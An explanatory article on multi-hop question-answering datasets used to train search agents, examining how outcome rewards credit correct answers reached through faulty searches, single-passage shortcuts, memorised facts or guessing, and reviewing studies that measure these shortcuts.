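# Correct answers from faulty searches in multi-hop question-answering training

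## What is a multi-hop question, and how is a search agent trained on it?

A multi-hop question is written to require combining facts from two or more sources. Researchers use such questions to train search agents, which are language models that send queries to a search engine, read the results and give an answer. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a question several times and a program scores each attempt by comparing the final answer with an answer key. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the key, so an agent that answers correctly by luck, from memory or from only part of the evidence gets the same reward as one that looked everything up.

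Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *QUEST* that developers mostly train research agents on questions with a single checkable answer, although people also want these agents to write long research reports, which have no answer key. Readers of such a report have to trust the search behind it.

### A question with two hops

The running example is a question from HotpotQA, a dataset of about 113,000 questions over Wikipedia. It asks for the former name of the animal that the Lomako reserve, a protected forest in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, exists to protect. According to one Wikipedia passage, the reserve protects the habitat of the bonobo, a species of ape. A second passage, about the bonobo, gives its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". Neither passage alone links the reserve to the former name, so a reader needs both. This is a bridge question, a multi-hop question in which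 one fact names an entity (here the bonobo) that is needed to find the next fact.

*A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022) formally defines a question q with answer a as multi-hop over a collection of passages C if C contains passages p₁, …, pₖ, with k greater than 1, that together entail that a answers q. In order, these passages form a reasoning chain, and each step in the chain is a hop. For the Lomako question, k is 2.

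The condition k > 1 is meant to exclude questions that one passage can answer, but it doesn't quite do so, because a passage that entails the answer by itself also entails it when paired with any other passage. The definition needs a stronger condition, that no single passage in C is enough to answer the question. Whether a question meets this condition depends on the collection as well as the wording. For example, HotpotQA supplies ten passages with the Lomako question, and Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* that only one of the ten is about an animal. A reader could copy the animal's former name from that passage without reading about the reserve.

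### Where the questions come from

To build the *HotpotQA* dataset, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed paid crowd workers the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles and asked them to write questions that needed both. For a bridge question, the first article linked to the second. For a comparison question, which often has a yes/no or either/or answer, both articles came from a list of similar things, such as high mountains. The team knew that some wordings would let a reader answer from one article alone. Asking which of two bands, Iron Maiden or AC/DC, is from the UK takes only one article, whereas asking whether they come from the same country takes two.

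HotpotQA has two settings. In the first, the model receives ten passages. Two are gold passages, which the dataset marks as needed for the answer, and eight are distractors, which are irrelevant passages added to make the question harder. In the second, the model has to find its evidence among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. Search agents work in a setting close to the second.

In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), Ho, Nguyen and colleagues used templates instead of crowd workers to write the questions. Their dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, has 192,606 questions generated from Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples such as "Abraham Lincoln, mother, Nancy Hanks Lincoln". To make a bridge question, the program joins two triples, sometimes using one of 28 logical rules (for example, a mother's father is a maternal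 grandfather). It also checks that the first article mentions the bridge entity but not the answer.

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) built multi-hop questions by chaining existing single-hop questions, so that the answer to one appears in the wording of the next. It dropped pairs in which a trained model could still answer the second question with the first answer blanked out. Crowd workers then phrased each chain as one question, which produced 24,814 questions of two to four hops.

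HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA have less strictly filtered training sets. Yang and colleagues kept 18,089 mostly single-hop questions in HotpotQA's, and Ho and colleagues kept 154,878 questions in 2WikiMultihopQA's that a single-hop model had solved.

Questions in all three datasets tend to name their starting points, so an agent can search for "Lomako" and be about halfway to the answer. Newer training sets try to leave out such names, and many follow the pattern of BrowseComp, a 2025 benchmark of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find. One BrowseComp question, reprinted in *DeepDive* (Lu, Hou and colleagues, 2025), contains no proper name to search for. It asks for a fictional character who sometimes addresses the audience, once had help from selfless ascetics, and had a television show of fewer than 50 episodes at some point between the 1960s and the 1980s.

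To produce questions of this type in bulk, Lu and colleagues take a random walk of five to nine steps through a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by relations. An attribute of the last entity becomes the answer. A language model then blurs details along the path, for instance by turning exact dates into ranges, and the team discards any question that GPT-4o with basic search solves in any of four tries. This produced 3,250 questions. *WebSailor* (2025) and *OpenSeeker* (2026) describe similar methods for web material. *OpenSeeker* justifies its method on the grounds that agents use telltale keywords to jump straight to an answer. *K2-Horizon* (2026) follows links between Wikipedia articles and discards a chain if any link lacks a supporting quotation from the source article.

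### From question to score

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a simple version of the training loop in *Search-R1*. They started from Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, and trained on HotpotQA mixed with Natural Questions, a general question-answering dataset. The prompt instructs the model to reason whenever it gets new information, search if it lacks some knowledge, and answer once it needs nothing more. Each query returns three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the model can take up to four actions by default.

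The paper prints several trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of the reasoning, queries, retrieved text and answer in one attempt. In one example, the question asks for the city and state where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. The model first writes that it needs to find this out, then issues a query about the perfume. The software pastes the results into the model's text, including a passage that names Britney Spears. A second query, for Spears's birthplace, returns a passage that gives McComb, Mississippi. The model runs a third search, on McComb, which it didn't strictly need, and then answers "McComb, Mississippi". The answer key has the same words, so the reward is 1. A comparison model trained without a search engine identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

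The score here is exact match: 1 if the answer is identical to the key after normalization (which removes capitals, punctuation and articles), and 0 otherwise. A softer score, F1, measures word overlap. It combines precision, the share of the answer's words that are in the key, with recall, the share of the key's words that are in the answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent answers the Lomako question with "dwarf chimpanzee" and the key is "pygmy chimpanzee". Exact match is 0. Half of the answer's words are in the key, so precision is 1/2, and half of the key's words are in the answer, so recall is 1/2. F1 is therefore also 1/2. If the answer is "President Barack Obama" and the key is "Barack Obama", precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.8.

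"Dwarf chimpanzee" is a defensible answer, since the bonobo passage lists it as a rarer name for the same ape. Exact match does reject defensible answers in practice. When asked for the title of Weezer's first album, Jin and colleagues' agent found a passage explaining that the album is self-titled and often called "The Blue Album". It answered "Weezer" and scored 0 because the answer key was "The Blue Album". Lu and colleagues use a language model to judge whether the answer agrees with the key, which should help in such cases. Their reward still depends little on the search, beyond requiring correct formatting at every step and subtracting a small penalty for repetitive queries.

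Training then uses the score to change the model. One widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent makes several attempts at the same question, five in the GRPO version of Search-R1, and the program compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Training makes the text of above-average attempts more probable and the text of below-average attempts less probable. This applies to everything the model wrote, including queries and reasoning, but Jin and colleagues exclude the retrieved passages, which the model did not write. Their default method is PPO, an older method that compares an attempt's score with a prediction from a second, learned model instead of a group average. Both methods use the same reward.

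Search-R1 training improves the model's final answers. On HotpotQA, the 7-billion-parameter model got 18.3% of answers exactly right with neither search nor training, 29.9% with a single round of retrieval, and 43.3% after Search-R1 training. These percentages count all correct answers, regardless of how well the model searched.

### Four routes to "pygmy chimpanzee"

The attempts in the table below are hypothetical, but each is a plausible way for an agent to reach the right answer to the Lomako question.

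| Attempt | What the agent searches for and reads | How it arrives at the answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound two-step search | Looks up the reserve and reads that it protects bonobos; looks up the bonobo and reads its former name | Joins the two facts | 1 |
| Single-passage match | Looks for Congolese animals with a former name and reads only the bonobo passage | Copies the former name without checking which animal the reserve protects | 1 |
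| Recall after an irrelevant search | Looks up the reserve's French name and gets passages about nature reserves in the Caribbean | Supplies both facts from memory | 1 |
| Lucky guess | Looks up Congolese wildlife and gets a list with gorillas, okapis and pygmy chimpanzees | Picks a name off the list | 1 |

The Caribbean reserves are a plausible example. HotpotQA supplies eight distractors with this question, and several describe reserves in Guadeloupe and Saint Barthélemy whose names, like Lomako's, include the French words for "nature reserve".

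Only the first of these searches is sound. The other three are faulty searches, meaning that the retrieved evidence does not establish the answer given, even if that answer is correct. The single-passage match comes closest to being sound, because the agent did read what people used to call the bonobo. But nothing it retrieved connects the bonobo with Lomako, and the same search would have produced the same answer if the reserve had protected okapis. An outcome reward gives all four attempts a score of 1, and if they are in the same GRPO group, they all receive the same credit.

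A shortcut is any route to the correct answer that skips evidence the question was meant to require. It need not involve a faulty search. For example, if one Wikipedia page stated both that Lomako protects the bonobo and that the bonobo was once called the "pygmy chimpanzee", an agent could read that page and stop. It would have skipped a hop, but its evidence would still establish the answer.

Real trajectories are harder to sort than invented ones. In one attempt that Jin and colleagues list as a success, the agent was asked whose death, dramatized in a stage play, helped to end the death penalty in Australia. It ran one search and found a passage on Ronald Ryan, the last person legally executed in Australia. The printed part of the passage describes the protests over Ryan's hanging and the end of capital punishment, but doesn't mention a play. The agent still wrote that it had found the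 dramatized death, and correctly answered "Ronald Ryan". This looks like a faulty search, but the paper prints only part of one of the three passages that each query returns, and the rest may have mentioned the play.

Another example listed as a success is the question of who is older, Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II. The agent found that Henry was born in 1949 and then searched for Hoyer's birth year. The passage printed in the paper has no birth date for Hoyer, but the agent gave 7 December 1973, either from memory or from text that the paper cut. The passage does list Hoyer on the roster of a collegiate baseball league in the summer of 1995, which is enough reason to think he is younger than a man born in 1949. So the search may well support the answer, even if it doesn't support the date the agent gave as its reason.

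## How many multi-hop questions can be answered from a single passage?

A reader given the ten passages that HotpotQA supplies with each question can answer about two-thirds of the dataset's bridge questions from just one of those passages. A reader who has to search all of Wikipedia can probably still answer about a third from one passage. Both estimates rest on 100 questions that Min and colleagues sorted by hand in 2019. Several other teams tested the dataset around then. Their models and scores are now far out of date, but Jin and colleagues used the same questions to train search agents in 2025.

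### Reading one passage at a time

Min and colleagues built a model that could not combine information from different passages. It was based on BERT, a small language model from 2018, and read the question with each of the ten passages separately. For each passage, it proposed an answer ("yes", "no" or a stretch of the passage) and scored how likely the passage was to contain no answer. It then gave the answer from the passage with the lowest score.

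This model scored 67.08 F1 on HotpotQA's validation questions. The best multi-hop models of the time scored less than three points higher, at 69.76, on the hidden test questions.

The share of questions that one passage can answer may be higher or lower than an F1 of 67 suggests, because partial matches and lucky guesses raise the score and a weak reader's mistakes lower it. So the team also tested people. Graduate students in language processing answered 200 bridge questions, some with all ten passages and some with nine. The missing passage was always the gold passage that doesn't contain the answer but that the question supposedly requires. For the Lomako question, that would leave the bonobo passage and eight distractors, with nothing about Lomako. Students with all ten passages scored 87.37 F1, and students with nine scored 82.06, about five points lower.

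The team also cut each question to five words, starting from the question word, which turns the Lomako question into "What is the former name". The model still scored 52.13 F1, more than three-quarters of its original score.

### Why one passage is often enough

To find out what made this possible, Min and colleagues went through 100 bridge questions by hand, along with the passages supplied for each.

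| Kind of bridge question | Example | Questions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both passages | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? | 27 |
| Weak distractors | Which government post did the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* hold? | 35 |
| Redundant clues | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? | 26 |
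| Plainly single-hop | When did the band Poison release a certain album? | 8 |
| Wrong or ambiguous answer key | | 4 |

A reader needs both passages to tell which university the Hefferline question is about, because the distractors mention several. In the Corliss Archer question, only one of the ten passages describes an actress with a government post, so a reader can copy the post without knowing who was in the film. The Lomako question works the same way because only one animal appears in its ten passages. Kaiser Ventures had only one founder, so a reader doesn't need the clue about shipbuilding.

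An agent can stop after reading who founded Kaiser Ventures and still have searched soundly, but its search is faulty if it copies the actress's government post without learning that she was in the film.

Comparison questions were harder to answer from one passage. The team used a program to sort them into three groups, though it couldn't sort 2% of them. In 45% of the questions, the reader has to compare two numbers or dates, for example to find out whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. The single-passage model scored 54.46 F1 on these. For another 36%, whether one passage is enough depends on what it contains. If the question is whether *Hot Rod* and *The Memory of Our People* are both magazines, a reader who learns that one of them isn't can stop there, but otherwise has to check the other. The model scored 56.16 on this group. The last group, 17%, can always be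 answered from one passage. For example, if the question is whether Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers came from England, a reader who learns that Roth didn't can conclude that Childers did. The model scored 70.54 on these. Since most comparison questions have only two possible answers, the scores of 54 and 56 are close to what guessing would give.

### Matching the words of the question

*Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) tested models that score each sentence, rather than each passage, separately against the question and pick the one most likely to contain the answer. On HotpotQA, a random pick is right for 5.4% of questions, while a simple model was right for 45.4% and a stronger one for 57.2%. The stronger model was right for 88.0% on SQuAD, whose questions are almost all single-hop, so HotpotQA is harder to answer this way, but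 by less than one would hope for a multi-hop dataset.

One of Chen and Durrett's example questions asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The intended route goes from the family to the Oberoi Group, then to Delhi. But the sentence that mentions Delhi also contains the words "hotel company" and "head office", so a model can find it by matching words. Chen and Durrett caution that their test may overestimate what a single-sentence reader can do, because some sentences contain several plausible answers. Finding the right sentence is also generally easier than giving the answer.

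They then made a multiple-choice version of HotpotQA, with the right answer and nine other names picked at random from the passages. A model given only the question and the ten options was right 68.01% of the time. Two models that were also given the passages scored 70.01% and 68.75%. The options probably made many answers easier to guess, for instance when a question asked for a city and few of the options were cities. Search agents usually write their answers without a list of options, so they don't get this particular help.

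*Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) gives an example of a question that can be answered by word matching. It asks what the IFFHS, a football statistics body, voted the father of goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel to be in 1992. A reader is meant to find out first that the father is Peter Schmeichel. But only one of the supplied passages mentions an IFFHS vote in 1992, and it gives the answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper". Jiang and Bansal found a shortcut of this kind in 26 of 50 randomly chosen bridge questions.

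In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) automated the count. Their program takes the five words on either side of the answer in the passage and drops common words such as "the". It reports a shortcut if at least two, and at least 65%, of the remaining words also appear in the question. The team chose these thresholds by checking 40 examples by hand. The program found the shortcut in 151 of 715 bridge questions (21%) from a subset of HotpotQA, but in 56 of 5,791 (1%) from 2WikiMultihopQA.

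Jiang and Bansal's figure of 52% is much higher than the 21% found for HotpotQA with a fixed rule about ten neighboring words. Their sample of 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is too small to explain the gap. The rule will miss matches that a person would notice, so 21% is probably too low. The low figure for 2WikiMultihopQA is more informative, since it can be compared with HotpotQA's under the same rule. 2WikiMultihopQA's questions are written from templates and contain few words beyond names and relations, which leaves little to match.

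However, many answers in 2WikiMultihopQA are in the first sentence of a passage, which gives models another clue. When Ho and colleagues added one unrelated sentence to each passage, a model trained only to give answers lost 13% of its exact-match score, while a model also trained to identify the supporting sentences and facts lost 9%.

### Do better distractors help?

Weak distractors account for the largest group in Min and colleagues' sample, so the team tried to replace them. For each question, they took the 50 Wikipedia opening paragraphs with the most similar wording and kept the eight that their single-passage model rated most likely to contain the answer. With these distractors, the model's score dropped from 67.08 to 46.84 F1. When the distractors also had to match the gold passages in type, such as people with people, it dropped to 40.73.

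When the team retrained the model on questions with the new distractors, its score rose to 60.10, or 58.42 with matching types, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. The retrained model still couldn't combine passages, so it must have learned to use other cues within single passages. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to build training questions this way, because a distractor that misleads today's model may not mislead the same model after training.

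Jiang and Bansal used a program to write new distractors instead of searching for existing ones. It copies the gold passage that contains the answer, changes the answer and replaces the names that link the passage to the other gold passage. One question asks for the headquarters of the company that once employed the singer Sachin Warrier. The true passage describes Tata Consultancy Services, in Mumbai, and the fake one describes "Valencia Street Circuit Limited", in Delhi. A reader who knows that Warrier worked for Tata can ignore the fake, but one who looks only for the word "headquartered" now has two cities to choose from.

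A standard model's exact match fell from 42.32% to 26.67% when Jiang and Bansal added four fake passages for each passage that contained the answer. In 96.3% of the cases where the fakes turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer came at least partly from a fake passage. Training on fakes raised the score to 37.65%. Unlike Min and colleagues' model, this one reads all the passages together, so it may have learned to connect them, or it may have found a new cue. When Jiang and Bansal also trained it to mark the supporting sentences, it scored 34.00% on the fakes without training on them and 44.65% with that training.

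Some multi-hop questions can be answered from a single passage whatever distractors are added, unless a distractor contradicts that passage. For example, one question asks who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's debut as a director. A passage about *The Babadook* states that it was Kent's debut and names the producers.

### Disconnected reasoning

A model that can't combine passages does well on HotpotQA, but that doesn't show whether ordinary models, which see all the passages at once, combine them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, designed a test for this before they built MuSiQue. The test is meant to detect what they call disconnected reasoning, in which a model finds each supporting fact without using one to find the other.

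One example question is "Which country became independent when the cold war started?" One passage dates the start of the cold war to 1947, and another dates India's independence to the same year. A sound reader takes the year from the first passage and uses it to pick out the second. A disconnected reader looks for any country that became independent at a stated time, finds only one, and answers "India". It separately looks for a passage about the cold war, again finds only one, and can then list both passages as its evidence. Its answer and evidence are both correct, although it never compared the two dates.

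The test for a question with two supporting passages has three steps:

1. Remove the first supporting passage, ask the question, and record the model's answer and its confidence.
2. Put that passage back, remove the second one, and ask again.
3. Keep whichever answer the model was more confident in, and compare it with the key.

If the answer is correct, the model reached it without seeing the two passages together. In the Lomako case, a model that looks for the only animal will still answer "pygmy chimpanzee" when the reserve passage is removed. When the bonobo passage is removed, it has no animal with a former name to choose, so it should have little confidence in its answer. The first answer, which is correct, is therefore selected because it has the higher confidence.

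When a question has more than two supporting facts, the test covers every way of splitting them into two groups. For n facts there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 splits, so three facts give three splits and four facts give seven. One successful split is enough to count as disconnected reasoning.

To divide up a model's score, the team compares its normal F1 on each question with its F1 on the split version:

F1 from combining facts = normal F1 − min(normal F1, split F1)

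If a model scores 1 on the normal question, the whole point counts as combining facts if it scores 0 on the split version, and none of it does if it scores 1 there too. XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 of those points came from combining facts. An older and much simpler model scored 60.2 and got roughly as many points from combining facts, so most of the progress between the two models was in disconnected reasoning.

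The method also detected a model that was disconnected by design. This version of XLNet read one passage at a time and, as expected, scored almost the same on the normal and split questions. Asking a model to identify the evidence was no safer a test than asking for the answer. After training on split questions, XLNet identified the supporting passages with an F1 of 91.2 without ever seeing both together.

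Trivedi and colleagues then made the questions harder to answer this way. Each question came in three versions, one with both supporting passages and two with one of them missing. The model got credit for its answer only if it also identified which versions had enough evidence. A model that takes the Lomako shortcut would fail, because it wouldn't detect that the reserve passage was missing. The change reduced the score that XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7 F1. The score of the XLNet that read one passage at a time fell from 67.4 to 44.1. That model could still get some credit by judging each passage separately and checking whether two of them looked relevant.

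These labels would be wrong if a distractor could replace the missing passage. The team asked crowd workers to check 115 questions and found only two where a distractor could.

The split test is unfair to models that already know some of the facts, as Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge, and this weakness matters more now than it did in 2020. A model that already knows Lomako protects bonobos can answer from the bonobo passage alone and still make the right connection, with one fact from the page and one from memory. The test counts this as disconnected reasoning. A model may also use both passages when it has them and guess when it doesn't. Similarly, the students who had all ten passages may well have combined the two gold ones, even though a different group scored nearly as well with one gold passage missing.

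### Current language models

*Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) ran similar tests on large language models. It added whole chains of plausible but wrong evidence to the supplied passages and found that these affected a range of models, including GPT-4.

In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in September 2026 on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. They asked each question with all the passages, then again after deleting the evidence for one hop. As a control, they deleted a similar amount of background text. The last column below is the share of deletions that made a model miss a question it had previously answered correctly. All figures are percentages averaged over the three models.

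| Dataset | Correct with all passages | Correct without some background text | Correct without one hop's evidence | Right answers lost when a hop's evidence goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 16.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 | 17.0 |
| MuSiQue | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 | 27.4 |
| HotpotQA with plausible distractors | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 | 48.9 |

On HotpotQA, the models' answers stayed right after 83% of the deletions. Much of this is probably due to memory, so we can't conclude that one passage is enough for 83% of the questions. Half of the deletions removed the hop that holds the answer in a typical bridge question. Even if the answers had stayed right after every deletion of the other hop, they must also have stayed right after about two-thirds of these deletions to average 83%. Comparison questions, which are easy to guess, may inflate that two-thirds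 a little, and the answer may also have remained in sentences that the team didn't delete.

Tao and colleagues partly separated the effect of memory from that of the passages by replacing the people, works and places in 73 MuSiQue questions with invented ones, so that models couldn't know the answers in advance. The share of right answers lost after a deletion rose from 23.3% to 57.9%, so the models still kept their right answers after about 42% of the deletions. The team had also split some facts into several pieces, so the rise isn't due to the new names alone.

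Adding complete false chains that led to other answers then raised the share of right answers lost to 91.3%. This suggests that most of the surviving answers had come from the same shortcut as in 2019, which was to pick the only thing in the passages that fitted the question. When the passages contained several, current models could mostly still find the right one. Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 94.5% correct to 89.0% when the false chains were added, whereas GPT-4o, a model from 2024, fell from 68.5% to 16.4%. Current models seem able to follow a chain of facts, but HotpotQA often doesn't require them to.

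Tao and colleagues didn't retrain any models on their new questions. Min and colleagues' single-passage model also did poorly with new distractors until it was trained on them.

### From ten passages to all of Wikipedia

A search agent has to find its passages in Wikipedia instead of choosing among ten. The 35 questions with weak distractors may then become true multi-hop questions, because Wikipedia has many actresses who went into government and many animals with former names. The 26 questions with redundant clues and the 8 plainly single-hop ones can still be answered from one passage. That makes 34 of 100 questions answerable from a single passage, with a margin of error of about nine points either way.

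Comparison questions make up about 21% of HotpotQA's validation set, and one passage is always enough to answer 17% of those. Across both question types, one passage is enough for roughly 30% of the validation set, even with the whole of Wikipedia to search. The share is probably higher in the training set, because about a fifth of its 90,564 questions are the mostly single-hop ones that Yang and colleagues kept.

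The single-passage model's score fell from 67 F1 to about 38 when it had to rely on ten passages from a simple word-matching search engine. The drop suggests a smaller problem in open search, but it is partly due to the search engine missing gold passages. For the Lomako question, the engine never found the bonobo passage, because the question doesn't contain the word "bonobo". With 500 retrieved passages the model scored 39.12, and when Min and colleagues added the two gold passages to those 500, it scored 53.12. About half of the 28-point drop from 67 to 39 is therefore due to missing gold passages and half to competition from the extra passages. An agent that writes its own queries can search more effectively than a single search with the words of the question, so it may find more of the passages that make a shortcut possible.

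Which gold passage an agent finds first also matters. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) measured how well embeddings, the numerical summaries of meaning that many search engines use, separate gold passages from distractors in 543 HotpotQA bridge questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the passage that names the bridge entity scored 0.927 and the passage that contains the answer scored 0.796. A search with the text of the Lomako question should therefore tend to find the passage about the reserve before the one about the bonobo, which is the intended order. An agent that has read only about the reserve still needs a second search, unless it can supply the rest from memory.

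The wording of the question can undo this advantage. Jiang and Bansal advise question writers not to make the last step too specific, and they contrast two of the earlier examples. The question about Schmeichel's father includes the voting body and the year, so an agent could search for IFFHS awards in 1992 and skip the family relationship. The last step of the Corliss Archer question mentions only a "government position", which is much less useful as a search term. Min and colleagues list the Corliss Archer question among their single-hop cases, but only because its ten passages happened to include just one suitable actress.

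An agent's own searches can recreate that situation, because it chooses its answer from the passages it has retrieved. The agent in Search-R1 gets three per query. If it searches for actresses who became diplomats and only one of the three passages is about an actress, its choice is as easy as that of a reader given the original ten passages, because it doesn't see the rest of Wikipedia.

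## How many can a model answer from memory or by guessing?

In closed-book tests, a language model sees only the question, without a search engine or passages. Models tested this way answer about a quarter of the questions in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA correctly. On MuSiQue, small models answer less than a tenth correctly, while GPT-5 answers a quarter. In one test of 2026 models on BrowseComp, the benchmark of hard-to-find facts, the best model answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four closed-book attempts.

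A model can reach "pygmy chimpanzee" from the Lomako question alone in three ways:

- **Recall and combine.** It knows that the reserve protects bonobos and that bonobos used to have this name, and puts the two facts together.
- **Direct association.** It connects "Lomako" with "pygmy chimpanzee" without using the fact that links them. Primatologists were already studying Lomako's apes in the 1980s, when "pygmy chimpanzee" was still a common name, so the two terms probably appear together in some of the text that models learn from.
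- **Guessing.** It picks a likely answer, since few Congolese animals are famous and have a well-known former name.

A closed-book score adds all three together. The difference matters to question writers because obscure facts make recall harder but don't stop a model from guessing "yes" or "no".

### Scores with and without search

Jin and colleagues compared Search-R1 with models that had no search engine. Some had no extra training, while others were trained with reinforcement learning to answer the same questions as Search-R1 by reasoning without searching. The table gives exact-match percentages for two sizes of Qwen2.5. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, all two-hop and written by hand, so its scores have a margin of error of up to about nine points.

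| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no extra training, no search | 18.3 | 25.0 | 3.1 | 12.0 |
| 7B, training without search | 24.2 | 27.3 | 8.3 | 29.6 |
| 7B, training with search | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.2 |
| 3B, no extra training, no search | 14.9 | 24.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 3B, training without search | 20.1 | 26.8 | 5.5 | 22.4 |
| 3B, training with search | 28.4 | 27.3 | 4.9 | 8.8 |

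On HotpotQA, the 7B model trained without search scored 56% as high as the one trained with search. The figure was 71% on 2WikiMultihopQA, 42% on MuSiQue and 69% on Bamboogle. The 3B model gained clearly from search only on HotpotQA, and its score on 2WikiMultihopQA rose by half a point. The lack of clear gains on the other datasets may be a quirk of the training run, because the instruction-tuned 3B model did better with search on all four.

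Closed-book scores also depend on how researchers ask the question. When Jin and colleagues prompted the untrained 7B model to reason step by step, its score fell from 18.3% to 9.2% on HotpotQA but rose from 12.0% to 23.2% on Bamboogle. A single closed-book score can therefore understate how many questions a model can answer from memory.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SSRL*, went further and trained models to write their own search results. The model writes a query, writes from memory what a search engine might return, and then answers. After this training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 34.4% on HotpotQA, 35.2% on 2WikiMultihopQA, 24.2% on MuSiQue and 54.4% on Bamboogle. Before training, it had scored 21.0%, 8.0%, 3.2% and 23.8% when answering directly. The same Llama model with Search-R1 training and access to Google scored 36.8%, 34.8%, 19.6% and 31.9%, so the model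 without a search engine did at least as well on every dataset except HotpotQA. The comparison is a little unfair to Search-R1, which was trained on Wikipedia passages but tested with Google results.

Larger models can answer more questions from memory. *Hi-Q* (2026) reports closed-book scores for GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, on 1,000 questions from each dataset: 29.4% on HotpotQA, 23.1% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 13.1% on MuSiQue. With the paper's search method, the same model scored 57.4%, 62.0% and 37.4%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 25.0% on MuSiQue closed-book, nearly twice GPT-4o-mini's score and more than the 7B Search-R1 model scored with a search engine. Models released since then probably score higher.

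### BrowseComp

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested recent models on BrowseComp with all tools removed, and counted a question as answered if any of four attempts was right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lowest, at 20.4%, and MiniMax M2.5 scored highest, at 44.5%. With search tools, they reached 69.8% and 73.0%, respectively.

Scores for a single attempt would be lower. If MiniMax M2.5 had the same chance p of answering each question in each independent attempt, then

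1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.445, so p ≈ 0.137

The chance varies from question to question, so the average for one attempt is higher than 13.7%. It would be as high as 44.5% if the model always got the same questions right. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives a range of 5.5% to 20.4%.

The results were similar on BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Six models scored between 19.7% and 44.5% closed-book, averaging 26.1%, again over four attempts. Older and smaller models did worse. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) found that GPT-5-mini had no usable memory of the answers. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, GPT-4.1 scored 14.58% with a keyword search engine but 93.49% when given the right documents. So a question set that requires search for one model may not require it for another.

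These scores probably come more from memory than from guessing. *LiveBrowseComp* also introduces 335 new questions that each depend on a fact published in the previous 90 days, and every model scored below 2% on them closed-book. The new questions don't seem harder to research, since people with a web search solved 31% of them and 30% of BrowseComp's. If models had been guessing the BrowseComp answers, they should have guessed more of the new ones too. However, the new questions are deliberately about events that got little coverage, so their answers may be harder to guess as well as harder to remember.

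### Direct associations

Suppose a model correctly names the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It may have recalled that Johansson was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Olympics that year. But Johansson is American, so "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" appear together in many documents, and the model could have connected them without using the year.

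Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, designed a test that removes such cases. (This is a different group from the Yang and colleagues who built HotpotQA.) It works as follows:

1. Join pairs of facts from Wikidata into two-hop questions, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born. Leave out pairs with an obvious direct link between the subject and the answer. This gives about 100,000 questions.
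2. Search 4.8 billion documents from public training collections. Drop a question if its subject and answer appear in the same document even once, under any of their names. This leaves 7,232 questions.
3. Ask the model each question without the subject, for example with "the person" in place of Scarlett Johansson's name. Drop the question for that model if it still gets the answer right, because it may be guessing.
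4. Count only questions for which the model knows both facts separately, and don't let it write down the bridge entity before it answers.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 8.4% of the remaining questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 7.6%. On a similar set of questions that had not been filtered this way, models scored about three times as high on average.

The 8% figure comes almost entirely from questions whose bridge entity is a year. These make up 96% of the 7,232 questions, and the two models scored 6.7% and 5.7% on them. On questions whose bridge entity is a country, of which there are only 166, they scored 82.6% and 84.5%. Some of the same researchers also found large differences between types of fact in an earlier paper, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024). They looked inside models processing prompts such as "The mother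 of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For certain types of fact, they found signs in more than 80% of prompts that the model recalled the bridge entity (here Stevie Wonder) and used it. On average, the evidence that models used the bridge entity was only moderate.

In most unfiltered questions, a model could have learned a direct association between the subject and the answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues checked an older set of 8,693 two-hop questions about celebrities and found that in 85% of them, the subject and answer appeared together in at least one document in a single public training collection. The share may well be high in HotpotQA too, because its bridge questions come from pairs of linked Wikipedia articles. Appearing in the same document makes a direct association possible, but it doesn't show that a model used one.

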